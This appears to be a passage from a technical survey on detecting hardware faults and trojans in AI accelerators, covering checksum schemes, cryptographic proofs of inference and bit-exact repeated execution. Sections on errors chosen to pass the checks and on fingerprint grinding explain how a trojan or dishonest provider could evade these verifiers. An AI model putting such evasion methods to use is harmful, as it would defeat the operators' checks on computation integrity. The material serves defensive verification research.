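| Normalisation | No | It divides each row by a number that depends on the whole row |
| Q, K and V | Yes | Products with W₁, W₂ and W₃ |
| Rotation of Q and K to mark each token's position | Not with plain sums | The rotation is linear but changes the sums |
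| Storage of K and V for later tokens | Only if the sums predate the error | Later products use whatever the memory returns |
| Attention scores | Yes | Product of Q and the transpose of K |
| Softmax | No | Exponentials and a division |
| Weighted sum of V, then W₄ | Yes | Matrix products |
| Adding each stage's output to its input | Possible | Addition preserves sums, but the operator has to extend the check to it |
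| Expert routing, in models that have it | Scores only | Picking the highest scores is a comparison |
| W₅, W₆ and W₇ | Yes | Matrix products |
| Activation function and entry-by-entry multiplication | No | Both are nonlinear |
| Conversion to 8-bit integers, if used | No | Rounding is nonlinear |
| Final scores for every possible next token | Yes | Matrix product |
| Choice of the next token | No | Softmax, a random draw and a comparison |
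| Training: gradients of the matrix products | Yes | Matrix products |
| Training: optimiser update | No | Squares, square roots and divisions |

Conversion to integers adds steps that the checksum does not cover. The chip typically divides a row by a scale factor, rounds it, multiplies the integers, and then multiplies the result by the scale factor. If it uses the wrong factor in the last step, the whole row is wrong even though the integer product passed the check.

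Fault studies often leave out the steps that matrix checksums do not cover. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) trains models on simulated hardware errors but applies those errors only to matrix products. Its results do not apply to the lookup, normalisation, rotation, nonlinear functions or additions, because it keeps those steps free of faults.

### Why sums do not pass through a nonlinear function

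The pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2) both add up to 4. Doubling every number gives (2, 6) and (4, 4), which both add up to 8. Someone who knows only the original sum can therefore predict the new one, and a checksum relies on this.

A plain checksum can't be carried through a nonlinear step such as an exponential. The pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2) both sum to 4, but e¹ + e³ is about 22.8 and e² + e² is about 14.8, so the original sum can't be used to check the result. The operator has to end the checksum before each nonlinear step and compute a new one from the step's output.

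### What a passed check certifies

A passed check is evidence that C equals AB for the matrices A and B used in the check, but not that those were the right matrices.

In the 2 × 2 example from the section on checksums, A had rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B had rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Suppose the chip changes the 5 to a 9 before it adds up the rows of B. The row sums of B become 15 and 15 instead of 11 and 15. The first row of the product is now (23, 22), which adds up to 45. The carried checksum is also 1 × 15 + 2 × 15 = 45, so the check passes despite the error. If the operator had stored the original row sums, the carried checksum would have been 41 and the check would have failed.

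During inference, an operator can guard against altered weights by computing their checksums in advance from a copy known to be good. The activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, have no such copy because the chip has only just computed them. If a faulty softmax produces wrong probabilities and the chip then computes checksums from them, the next matrix product still passes its check. Freivalds' check has the same limitation unless the checker gets its inputs from another source.

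Training also makes the weights harder to protect. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second to decide how far to move the weight. If an update is wrong, checksums computed from the new weights include the error, so later products with those weights will pass the check.

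### Share of the arithmetic and effect on the output

Matrix checksums cover almost all operations. *ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that matrix products make up 99.3% to 99.7% of the operations in the attention stage of four language models. Their share of running time is lower because exponentials use slower special circuits. According to *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026), the attention program FlashAttention-4 calculates 10–25% of the exponentials in each row on the ordinary multiply-and-add circuits instead. As matrix products get faster, the softmax takes up a larger share of the running time.

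Choosing the next token takes even less arithmetic. A model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion operations per token. If its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and choosing among them takes about ten operations for each, the choice accounts for around 0.008% of the total. But an error in this step can produce the wrong token even when every matrix product is correct.

For random faults, the expected harm from a step depends on how often errors occur in it and how much damage each one does. An adversary can choose where to introduce an error, so the damage per error matters much more than the amount of arithmetic in the step.

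In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) measured this damage on three language models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters. In each trial they flipped one random bit, either in a stored weight or in a value the model had just computed. The table shows average accuracy for flips in computed values. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, GSM8K of maths problems and HumanEval of programming tasks.

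| Task | No fault | Fault while reading the prompt | Fault while generating the first token | Fault at a later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 82.8% | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| GSM8K | 61.2% | 60.4% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| HumanEval | 42.4% | 40.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |

The first token is the most sensitive to faults, but BoolQ exaggerates this because the first token is the answer, so later errors cannot change it. HumanEval may exaggerate it too, because some later faults could have come after the model had finished a short program. Later tokens can still matter. In one maths problem, faults at two steps reduced accuracy by up to 10%, although faults at most steps left the answer unchanged.

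Within the last layer, errors in the product with W₇, which checksums cover, reduced BoolQ accuracy the most, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Huang and colleagues estimate that protecting only the products that keep or reduce the width of the data, such as those with W₄ and W₇, would prevent 80–90% of the accuracy loss while covering about 31% of the matrix arithmetic. This suggests that checksums are useful against random faults, although the estimate is based on operation counts rather than measured running time.

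Normalisation has no checksum, and errors in it did about as much damage as errors in the products that compute Q, K and V, even though it takes very little arithmetic. The expert router is also highly sensitive to errors. It holds less than 0.1% of the model's parameters, so a random fault rarely hits it, but an adversary could target it.

Flipping a bit in the stored K and V rows reduced accuracy on a set of science questions by only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between layers. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.2% without faults, 82.5% with faults in layer 8, and 73.3% with faults in layer 9.

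These experiments do not measure the effect of a faulty random draw, because the models always chose the token with the highest score. The experiments also used single flipped bits, whereas many of the faults that Tung and colleagues simulated corrupted a large block of values.

Huang and colleagues also tested a check that covers every step for the first token, including the nonlinear ones. The chip generates the token twice from the same stored K and V and compares the results. The check detected 82.2% of the faults that reduced accuracy, and it increased the time to the first token by 3.4%. Most of the missed faults had already corrupted the stored K and V, so both attempts started from the same wrong numbers.

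Monitoring the loss during training can understate the harm an error will do. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in 100,000 values at 1% of the training steps of two small models. Errors in V and in the W₅ to W₇ stage caused some of the largest immediate jumps in the loss, but these mostly faded. Errors in Q and K caused smaller jumps, because the softmax hides much of their initial effect, but led to the largest differences at the end of training.

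A checksum on the products that compute Q and K would miss errors that arise when the chip later normalises or rotates them. Xia and colleagues therefore recompute the whole path to Q and K. They did not inject errors into the weights or the optimiser's running averages, so their results do not cover a faulty update.

### ATTNChecker: carrying checksums through attention

Liang and colleagues designed ATTNChecker to stop extreme values from ruining a training run. In their tests, a single infinity in V made the loss undefined every time, and training cannot recover from this without going back to an earlier copy of the model. The check divides the six matrix products of attention into three groups:

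1. The chip adds up the columns of X and multiplies these sums by W₁ and W₂, which gives the column sums that Q and K should have. It carries both sets into the product of Q and the transpose of K and checks only the resulting scores.
2. After the softmax, the chip forms new column sums from the probabilities. It also carries row sums of W₃ into V. It then multiplies the probabilities by V and checks the result.
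3. It carries the column sums of that result through the product with W₄ and checks the final output.

Carrying the sums forward catches some altered inputs. For example, a wrong entry in K corrupts a whole column of scores. The column checksums still match, because the chip calculates them using the wrong K. But the row checksums use the sums carried from X, which are correct, so they reveal the error.

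ATTNChecker cannot locate an error from an infinite discrepancy, so it searches for the extreme value directly and reconstructs the correct value from the checksum and the other entries. It detected and corrected every error in tests that used infinities, "not a number" (NaN) codes and near-infinite values. Infinities and NaNs were rare in the GPU simulation by Tung and colleagues, so these tests provide little evidence of how well ATTNChecker handles most hardware errors.

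The softmax remains unprotected. If it returns an ordinary-looking wrong probability, the new column sums include the error and the later checks pass.

### FT-Transformer: checking exponentials with a product

Modern attention programs work through the scores in small blocks and never write the whole table of scores to memory. Separate checks on each step would need that table, and in the tests reported in *FT-Transformer*, this approach ran out of memory at 16,000 tokens. FT-Transformer instead puts the checks inside a single attention program:

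1. It carries sums of K through the multiplication by Q, which gives the expected sum of each small group of scores.
2. To prevent overflow, the softmax subtracts the largest score in a row from every score in that row. The program adjusts the expected sums to match.
3. It takes the exponential of each expected sum and compares this with the product of the individual exponentials.
4. It adds up the exponentials in each row and checks that the total is within the possible range. The softmax divides by this total.
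5. The remaining steps are linear, so it carries sums of V through them and checks the output at the end.

Step 3 works because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. For example, the scores 1 and 3 add up to 4, and e¹ × e³ equals e⁴, about 54.6. The sum of the scores therefore determines the product of the exponentials, but not their sum.

The range check in step 4 is much looser. For scores of 1 and 3, subtracting the largest leaves −2 and 0, whose exponentials add up to about 1.14. The largest score always contributes 1, and no score can contribute more, so any total between 1 and 2 passes. With 4,096 tokens, the upper limit is 4,096. *FT-Transformer* defends this by noting that a wrong total scales all the probabilities in a row equally, so the most relevant tokens still receive the most attention.

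The product and range checks take much less time than repeating the softmax. On an A100 GPU, the checks added about 14% to the running time of attention in both a medium-sized configuration and a larger one, while repetition added 62.5% in the medium-sized configuration and 30.6% in the larger one.

However, the softmax check had a false alarm rate of 5.9%, which means it flagged about one correct result in 17. At that rate, an operator could recompute after each alarm but could not use the alarms to find defective chips.

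Newer attention programs may also need a wider tolerance. *FT-Transformer* used a relative threshold of 0.000007 for the exponentials, but the approximation in FlashAttention-4 can be off by up to 0.000088, so a check with the old threshold would probably flag some correct results.

### Flash-ABFT: one check for the whole of attention

*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) proposes Flash-ABFT, which replaces the separate checks with a single comparison. The chip adds up each row of V, attaches the sum to that row as an extra entry, and processes it like the other entries. The extra entry of the output should then equal the sum of the others.

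Suppose V has rows (1, 2) and (3, 5), with sums 3 and 8, and the softmax gives the rows probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The output is (2.5, 4.25), which adds up to 6.75. The extra entry is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 8, which is also 6.75.

Suppose a faulty softmax returns 0.5 and 0.5 instead. The output becomes (2, 3.5), which sums to 5.5, and the extra entry is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 8, also 5.5. The check passes because both sides use the same wrong probabilities. Flash-ABFT therefore carries a checksum across the softmax but does not verify the softmax itself. It can detect an error that affects only the output or only the extra entry.

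This makes the reported detection rate of 97–99% hard to explain. The test flipped random bits in a simulated accelerator's registers, including those that store Q. An error in those registers should change both sides of the comparison equally. Titopoulos and colleagues also assume that the memory supplying Q, K and V is protected separately.

| | ATTNChecker | FT-Transformer | Flash-ABFT |
|---|---|---|---|
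| Faults tested | One infinite, undefined or almost infinite value at a random position | Random bit errors; the softmax check assumes one at a time | Mainly one random bit flip in a register |
| Detected | 100% | 92.5% in matrix products, 97.2% in the softmax | 96.9–98.9% |
| Overhead | 11% of attention time, 7% of a training step | 13.9% of attention time; 4.7% of inference time in simulations | About 5% of chip area and under 2% of power, both simulated |
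| Softmax errors that can pass | Ordinary-looking wrong probabilities | Wrong totals within the allowed range | Wrong scores or probabilities |

The detection rates are not directly comparable because each test used different faults. Flash-ABFT's overhead is for a new accelerator with the check built in, so it can't be used to predict the running time on an existing GPU.

### Errors chosen to pass these checks

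All three evaluations used random faults, and none included an adversary who knew the check. The designs leave such an adversary several options.

A trojan could go undetected by ATTNChecker if it altered the probabilities after the softmax but before the chip computed the new sums, and by Flash-ABFT if it altered the scores themselves. Replacing the plain sums of V with secret random ones would not prevent this, because the wrong probabilities would still affect both sides of the check equally.

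FT-Transformer is harder to evade, but balanced changes still work. If a trojan changes two scores in the same group from 1 and 3 to 2 and 2, neither their sum nor the product of their exponentials changes. If these are the only two scores in the row, the probabilities change from 12% and 88% to 50% each. A trojan could also exploit the range check. If the correct total for a row of 4,096 tokens is 10 and the chip uses 4,000 instead, the attention output for that row shrinks to 1/400 of its correct size. The final check still passes because the program divides the checksum by the same wrong total.

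A trojan could also bypass the attention checks by changing the choice of the next token. Its circuit would have to distinguish token selection from the chip's many other comparisons, which may be difficult, but it would need to change only one number.

A trusted processor can compute the nonlinear steps itself, as in Slalom, but it then has to receive every intermediate result. Checking only the choice of the next token takes much less data. The processor needs the final scores, which a matrix check can cover, and the seed for the random draw. With 128,000 possible tokens and two bytes per score, the scores take up about 256 KB per generated token.

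## Where the check runs and what must be trusted

Every check described so far ends with a comparison that some chip has to carry out. If the chip that computed the product also does the comparison, a trojan in it can return any wrong product and change the verdict from "different" to "equal", no matter how secret the random vector is or how tight the tolerance is.

A check that runs on the same chip as the computation still works against most defects and against a trojan whose designer did not anticipate the check. If the designer did anticipate it, the operator has to run the check where the trojan cannot reach it.

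### Four places for the check

| Place | Data that has to move | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Same chip | None | The whole chip |
| Another chip in the same server | Over the links between chips | The second chip, and the software that feeds both chips and compares their results |
| Trusted processor or enclave | Over the link to the host processor | The processor's maker, its firmware and its keys |
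| Independent machine | Over a network | That machine, its copy of the weights and the people who run it |

An enclave protects against wrong arithmetic only if the check runs inside it. Many data-centre processors and some GPUs offer enclaves and can provide remote attestation, a signed statement of what software is running. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as proof that nobody has tampered with the code on an AI chip. But a hardware trojan in a multiplier does not change the code, so the chip would pass attestation and still multiply incorrectly.

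Attestation also depends on the chip's maker. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the maker's root keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to information leaks, as things the user has to trust. It cites H100 measurements in which these protections reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one.

### Moving the data

A checker outside the chip has to receive the data it checks, and moving that data can take longer than the computation itself. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes 1.1 trillion operations, or about 1.4 milliseconds on a GPU that sustains 800 teraFLOP/s (trillion floating-point operations per second). In bfloat16, the two inputs and the product take up about 403 MB. A link that carries 64 GB/s, roughly the speed of a PCIe 5.0 connection between a GPU and its host processor, takes 6.3 milliseconds to move them.

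The operator can reduce data transfer to the checker by storing the weights there in advance. If the checker also computes the nonlinear steps, as in Slalom, it can work out each input from earlier outputs and needs to receive only the product.

| What the GPU sends | Data per product | Time at 64 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs and the product | 403 MB | 6.3 ms |
| Activations and product, with the weights already at the checker | 268 MB | 4.2 ms |
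| Product only | 134 MB | 2.1 ms |
| Activations and product for 1 in 20 products | 13 MB on average | 0.21 ms |
| 256 of the 8,192 rows of activations and product | 8.4 MB | 0.13 ms |

Sending the product alone takes longer than computing it, so at these speeds the checker cannot check every product. Sampling fits easily within the link's capacity but misses more faults. A random sample of 256 rows will almost certainly include a wrong row if a fault corrupts half the rows of a product, but it will miss a single wrong row 97% of the time.

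For larger matrices, the transfer takes less time relative to the multiplication, because arithmetic intensity rises with n. With the same chip and link, moving all three matrices takes as long as the multiplication when n is about 37,500.

Faster chips make the problem worse. NVIDIA rates its Blackwell Ultra GPU at 15,000 teraFLOP/s in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format. At that peak rate, the example multiplication takes 0.073 milliseconds. The inputs shrink to a quarter of their bfloat16 size, but if the product stays in bfloat16, the three matrices take up about 201 MB. Moving them at 64 GB/s takes 3.1 milliseconds, which is 43 times as long as the multiplication, or 21 times as long with a link twice as fast. The connection between the two halves of a Blackwell Ultra carries 10 TB/s and could move them in 0.02 milliseconds, but both halves belong to the same GPU from the same maker.

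Some checks need very little data. The final scores for one token, about 256 KB in the earlier example, cross the 64 GB/s link in 4 microseconds. An independent machine that reruns the whole model needs only the text, about 32 KB for 8,192 tokens, and the settings, including any random seed. But it must repeat all the arithmetic, so it needs a comparable chip of its own.

### What the checked chip must not control

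Wherever the check runs, the checker has to keep three things from the chip:

- the random vector, until the chip has returned its product;
- the choice of which results to check, until the chip can no longer change any of them;
- the verdict, including what happens if the chip sends nothing.

If the selection of results to check reaches a chip before the results are fixed, the chip can compute the selected results correctly and alter the others. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system in which the provider first commits to the results by publishing cryptographic fingerprints of the intermediate results between all the blocks of a model, and then proves that a few selected blocks are correct.

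In most of its experiments, the selection was calculated from the fingerprints, with no outside source of randomness. A dishonest provider could therefore vary the fingerprints until the selection missed every altered block. According to Song, such a search took 12.5 milliseconds. The system selects only three of the inner blocks at random, so if half of the inner blocks were wrong, the selection would miss them all about one time in eight, and the provider would need about eight attempts on average. The checker can prevent this by basing the selection on a random number that it draws after receiving the fingerprints.

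Fingerprinting can be fast. In a Llama-2-7B test reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to all the intermediate results took 5.8 milliseconds, and revealing each selected one took 0.007 milliseconds. The scheme's security depends partly on an assumption about how well its samples distinguish honest runs from dishonest ones.

A chip could swap a product after the checker has verified it. To prevent this, the checker must confirm that each layer's input follows from the previous layer's checked output, and the operator must release only the answer the checker has confirmed.

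### SecCheck: fast untrusted cores and slow trusted ones

In *SecCheck*, Kalayappan and Sarangi designed a system for an organisation that can make its own trusted processor cores, but only slow ones, and buys faster cores from outside. Their central rule is that no result may reach an outside device until a trusted core has verified it and everything it depends on.

The system divides a program into tasks. The next task can usually start as soon as a fast core finishes the previous one, while a trusted core is still checking. A scheduler chooses one of four methods for each task:

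1. A trusted core reruns the task and compares the results.
2. Both cores run the task together, and the fast core sends hints that help the trusted core keep up. In the simulated tasks, this took about 1.3 times as long as the fast core alone.
3. The trusted core tests a property that any correct result must have, if there is one that is quick to test.
4. One fast core runs the task alone so that later tasks can start, while another fast core and a trusted core run it together with hints.

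With trusted cores half as fast as the untrusted ones, the overhead was typically 10–17%, rising to 19–33% with only one trusted core. Running everything on trusted cores would have added 100%. These percentages measure the average delay before verified results can leave the system. They exclude the chip area and power used by the additional cores, which Kalayappan and Sarangi acknowledge are high. Their simulations used small automotive and telecommunications programs, typically with fewer than ten tasks, and no neural networks.

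A trusted processor is likely to be much less than half as fast as a modern GPU, so it could not keep up by rerunning the work. Testing a property of the result, as Freivalds' check does, is more promising. With n = 8,192, one round takes about 1/2,700 of the arithmetic in the matrix product, so a processor that performs 0.3 trillion operations per second could keep pace with the 800 teraFLOP/s GPU. It would also have to read 403 MB from its own memory every 1.4 milliseconds, or about 290 GB/s, and the link would still have to deliver the data.

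Neural networks also allow checking to overlap with computing. A GPU can start the next layer before the checker finishes the previous one, as long as the operator holds back the reply until checking is done. In training, if the checker found an error after the weights were updated, the operator would have to return to an earlier copy of them.

### Proving a computation without trusting the chip

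With a cryptographic proof, the untrusted chip does most of the checking work, so the matrices don't have to be moved. The chip, called the prover, sends a result and a proof to a verifier on a trusted machine. The verifier has only a tiny probability of accepting a false result, even if the prover's hardware is compromised.

Many of these systems use the sum-check protocol. *Range-Arithmetic* (Rahimi and Khalaj, 2025) uses it to verify n × n matrix products. The verifier's work grows with n², and communication grows only with log n. Random weights first reduce the claim about the whole product to a claim about one dot product. Suppose its vectors are (1, 2) and (3, 4). The correct result is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, but the chip returns 12.

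1. The formulas 1 + t and 3 + t give the first entries of the two vectors at t = 0 and the second entries at t = 1. Their product is g(t) = t² + 4t + 3, and g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The verifier asks for g. To support its claim of 12, the chip must send a different quadratic, such as t² + 5t + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12.
3. The verifier draws a random t, for example 5. The chip's formula gives 53, but (1 + 5) × (3 + 5) is 48, so the verifier rejects the claim.

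Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of t, so the false claim passes with probability at most 2/|F|, where |F| is the number of possible values of t. Each round halves the length of the vectors, so vectors with 8,192 entries take 13 rounds. The verifier does not need the vectors for the last step, because the prover commits to the matrices at the start and later proves the two values the verifier needs.

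Proofs can also cover steps that matrix checksums miss. For rounding, the prover supplies the rounded number and a remainder. To round 45/8 to 6, it adds 4 (half of 8) to 45 and shows that 49 = 8 × 6 + 1. The verifier checks that the equation holds and that the remainder is between 0 and 7. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses lookup tables for the nonlinear functions, and its proofs cover every generated token, the random draws and the decision to stop.

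Sable derives the verifier's random challenges from the prover's messages, as *Seal, Then Sample* does. This is safe here because a false claim passes about once in 2¹⁰³ attempts, too rarely for a prover to succeed by retrying.

The operator still has to trust the machine and software that verify the proof. Anthropic's proof system, FlashProve, includes a fast verifier and a slow reference version written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the two agreed on every test proof. It adds that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match. The verifier also needs a reliable fingerprint of the model. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, notes that customers must get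 it from a trusted party other than the service they are checking.

### What a proof costs

| System and model | Proving speed | Multiple of normal computing time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per inference | Not reported | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41–50 | 135 MiB | 19 seconds on one processor core |
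| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | About 110 tokens per second | 71–93 | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds on 24 threads |

The multiples have different baselines. Solberg compares Sable with his own program for running the same integer model. The FlashProve figure, as Song cites it, compares the GPU time for a proof with the time eight H100s take to process the prompt using ordinary 8-bit software. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports slowdowns of 249 to 341 times for one layer in its own tests and about 10 to 1,000 times in published systems.

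Rerunning the model on a trusted chip takes about as much computation as the original run, so a proof is worth generating mainly when no trusted chip is fast enough or when the verifier is not allowed to see the weights. Proving one in every 100 requests with FlashProve would add 71–93% to the GPU time spent on prompts.

Proving training is further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, while a single training step for a large model can involve millions of tokens.

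### The integer model and the model in use

These proof systems work with integers, so they prove the computation of an integer version of the model. Solberg's integer version chose the same most likely token as the bfloat16 model at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. The difference affects overall ability less. For two other models, the integer version's scores on tests of general knowledge and maths stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original's.

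Solberg cites disagreement for FlashProve at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. If each token independently had a 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match in full less than 0.1% of the time. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched FlashProve's integer model at every position.

An honest provider therefore has to serve the integer model or use a looser test. FlashProve offers an optional test that accepts some tokens other than the integer model's first choice. Under this test, a trojan in the chip that serves the floating-point model could replace a token with a close alternative, and the change might pass as an ordinary numerical difference.

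Song's system, FlashProve-Next, checks random parts of the floating-point computation, with a tolerance for each operation. Proving a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. The system is designed to catch providers who save money by substituting a cheaper model, and its default settings do not guarantee catching errors that affect less than half of the total compute or less than half of the generated tokens. A trojan that changes one token in a long reply would fall far below both limits.

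## Running the same computation twice on the same chip design

In the systems above, proving a model's output took roughly 40 to 90 times as long as computing it. Dual execution, in which the operator runs the same computation twice and compares the results, adds only about 100% to the computation. A mismatch shows that at least one run went wrong, but not which one. Triple execution adds a third run and accepts any answer that at least two runs produce. This raises the overhead to about 200%, but an operator who starts the third run only after a mismatch keeps it close to that of dual execution.

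The main advantage of repetition is that it covers operations such as the softmax, the choice of the next token and the optimiser update. In the hypothetical fleet of the first section, checksums required the work of 30 extra chips and missed 109 of the 1,000 wrong results each day. Duplicating everything would require 1,000 extra chips, but it would miss almost none of the wrong results if the two runs used different chips.

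Running a computation twice on one chip catches errors that come and go, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. A permanent defect may give the same wrong answer both times, as core 59, a faulty processor core at Facebook, would have done. Two chips are unlikely to have the same defect, but each needs its own copy of the weights, and a trusted machine has to give both the same inputs and compare their results.

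### What makes two runs agree to the last bit

If two correct runs always agree exactly, the comparison needs no tolerance. GPUs do not guarantee exact agreement by default. *Seal, Then Sample* reports that 16 of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input matched the original token for token.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, separates two reasons the same computation can give different results. Some GPU programs use atomic additions, in which groups of threads add their partial sums to the same memory location in whatever order they finish. That order depends on memory delays, clock speed and temperature, so it can change from run to run. More often, the order stays the same across identical runs but depends on the software version or, as Thinking Machines found, the batch size.

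An operator can therefore get identical results by avoiding atomic additions, fixing the order of every sum, and handling the batch size in one of two ways. The first is to use batch-invariant programs, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system that chooses its GPU programs and their settings based only on the model and the hardware, not the current batch. It comes with proofs that a request's scores stay the same to the last bit, assuming the compiler works correctly. Cankaya says that the batch-invariant programs from Thinking Machines reduce throughput by about 20%, but notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the ones its V4 models use.

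The other way is to leave the software alone, record the size of each batch, and use the same size in the second run.

### Bit-exact verification of inference

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested the second approach with vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running language models. He modified neither program and used no special settings for repeatability. Under fixed conditions, repeated runs matched bit for bit, except for some models with integer weights whose GPU programs used atomic additions. The number of other requests in a batch affected the result, but their content never did. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the number also had no effect while the model processed the prompt.

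Different physical chips of the same model also gave the same results. In ten runs on each of seven GPU products, two versions of the A100 matched each other, and two versions of the H100 matched each other and the H200. Results differed between the A100, A40, H100 and L40S.

To make a run repeatable, the operator has to log five things:

1. the GPU model;
2. the exact weights, in the number format used;
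3. how the software divided the model among chips, both for reading prompts and for generating text;
4. the software versions, including any custom GPU programs;
5. the batch size at each forward pass.

The first four rarely change while a model is in use, and the fifth is one integer per pass. If a pass mixes requests in the prompt-processing stage with requests in the text-generation stage, the log must also record each request's stage and length. Repeating the choice of tokens also requires the sampling settings and random seed.

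The second run can use an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for such processors that reproduces the rounding of the A100, L40, L40S and H100. It adds products in the same order as each chip, rounds to bfloat16 at the same points, and looks up the chip's approximate exponentials in a 4 GB table covering every possible 32-bit input. For the feed-forward stage of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, its results were identical to those of all four GPUs when they used an open library of matrix programs. For the attention stage on an A100, it matched all 71 million intermediate values at a sequence length of 4,000 tokens.

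Cankaya checked a complete pass through the model only on the A100, with inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. NVIDIA's closed-source standard library caused some mismatches on other chips. On the H100, with a 100-token input, 37.9% of the entries in one matrix product differed because the library switched to a program that the emulator did not cover. The H100 results matched for inputs of 250 tokens or more.

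The study covers inference only. In training, the backward pass and the all-reduce can introduce atomic additions, and some versions of a common attention program use them to compute gradients. Deterministic alternatives exist, and according to Cankaya, developers of the largest models already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce.

### Hawkeye: recovering the rounding rules of a GPU

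An emulator must follow arithmetic rules that the chip's maker does not fully publish. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out these rules for Tensor Cores, the GPU's matrix units, by feeding in products chosen to reveal each one. To find the order of addition, for instance, they gave a group of terms large values that cancel and made the remaining terms tiny. If the chip adds the group separately, the large values cancel before the tiny ones are added, and the result is the same as if the whole group had been zero. If the chip adds all the terms together, the tiny ones are lost because they are too small for the digits it keeps alongside the large values.

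Researchers found that Ampere chips such as the A100 add the running total and the first eight products, then add the next eight to the result. Hopper chips such as the H100 add the running total and all sixteen products in one step. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number.

These rules can produce different answers even when every chip works as designed. Suppose the first product is 16,777,216, the second is −16,777,216, the ninth is 1/64, and the rest are zero. An Ampere chip cancels the large pair first and returns 1/64. A Hopper chip lines up all sixteen products with the largest, loses the small one and returns 0.

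In tests on 100,000 random 16 × 16 products, the emulator's results matched the GPU's exactly. Badash and colleagues also report reproducing 4,096 × 4,096 products exactly, which took 41 to 53 seconds each on an Apple M4 Pro processor. The 800 teraFLOP/s GPU from the previous section would need about 0.17 milliseconds for each, so the emulator is roughly 300,000 times slower. The emulator covers only matrix products, whereas Cankaya's program also covers the other steps of a transformer.

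### EigenAI: the cost of determinism

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a commercial system that makes inference repeatable so that others can check it by running it again. Its matrix programs add in a fixed order, use no atomic additions and do not depend on the batch size. The company measured the cost on H100s, with batches of eight requests and 1,024 tokens:

| Part of the computation | Overhead of determinism |
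|---|---|
| Matrix products | 2.4% |
| Mixed-precision products | 4.1% |
| Complete inference | 1.8% |

If making a run deterministic adds 1.8% to its computation, two deterministic runs would take about 104% more computation than one ordinary run. The 1.8% overhead is far below the 20% that Cankaya cites for an earlier system, but nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed it.

Every result matched across 10,000 runs on two separate H100 machines. Changing the batch size by up to 20% and running other jobs on the same GPUs made no difference. No results matched between an A100 and an H100. During testing, Alves and colleagues also found runs whose results differed because of faulty memory, and they solved the problem by turning on the memory's error-correcting codes.

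EigenAI therefore requires the original run and every repeat to use the same GPU model. This makes honest runs easy to compare, but the GPUs could all contain the same trojan.

### Four kinds of fault

If the operator runs the same work on one defective chip and one sound chip, the results differ whenever the defect affects the output. With a second sound chip, the operator can use a majority vote to select the result on which the two sound chips agree.

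Suppose 20% of a fleet's chips come from a shipment in which someone planted a hardware trojan, and the operator chooses chips at random. When an input activates the trojan, both chips in a pair are compromised 4% of the time and return the same wrong answer. Only one is compromised 32% of the time, and the results differ. With three chips and a majority vote, at least two are compromised 10.4% of the time, and the wrong answer wins. Voting therefore releases more wrong answers than stopping at any mismatch between two chips, so the operator should investigate every split vote. An operator who knows which shipment each chip came from can do better by always pairing chips from different shipments.

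A trojan that is built into every chip of the same design and triggered by particular data can evade this check. In the earlier example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the bottom-left entry of the product should be 43. Suppose the trojan adds 4 to this entry whenever a 3 and then a 4 arrive from the same row of A. Both chips receive the same numbers, so both return 47 and the comparison passes. This is a common-mode failure, in which several copies give the same wrong answer for the same reason. Adding identical chips and taking a majority vote does not help, because they all return 47.

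Researchers have designed trojans of this kind for neural networks. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) try to make a network misclassify one specific input without changing its predictions on other data. The trojan of Warnecke and colleagues identifies certain weights by the memory addresses from which the chip loads them, and replaces them with altered ones. Two chips that load the same model from the same addresses would make the same replacement if the attacker had programmed both. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that an attacker might put the trojan in every vehicle of a type but program it only in selected targets. Comparing a programmed chip with an unprogrammed one would expose the difference.

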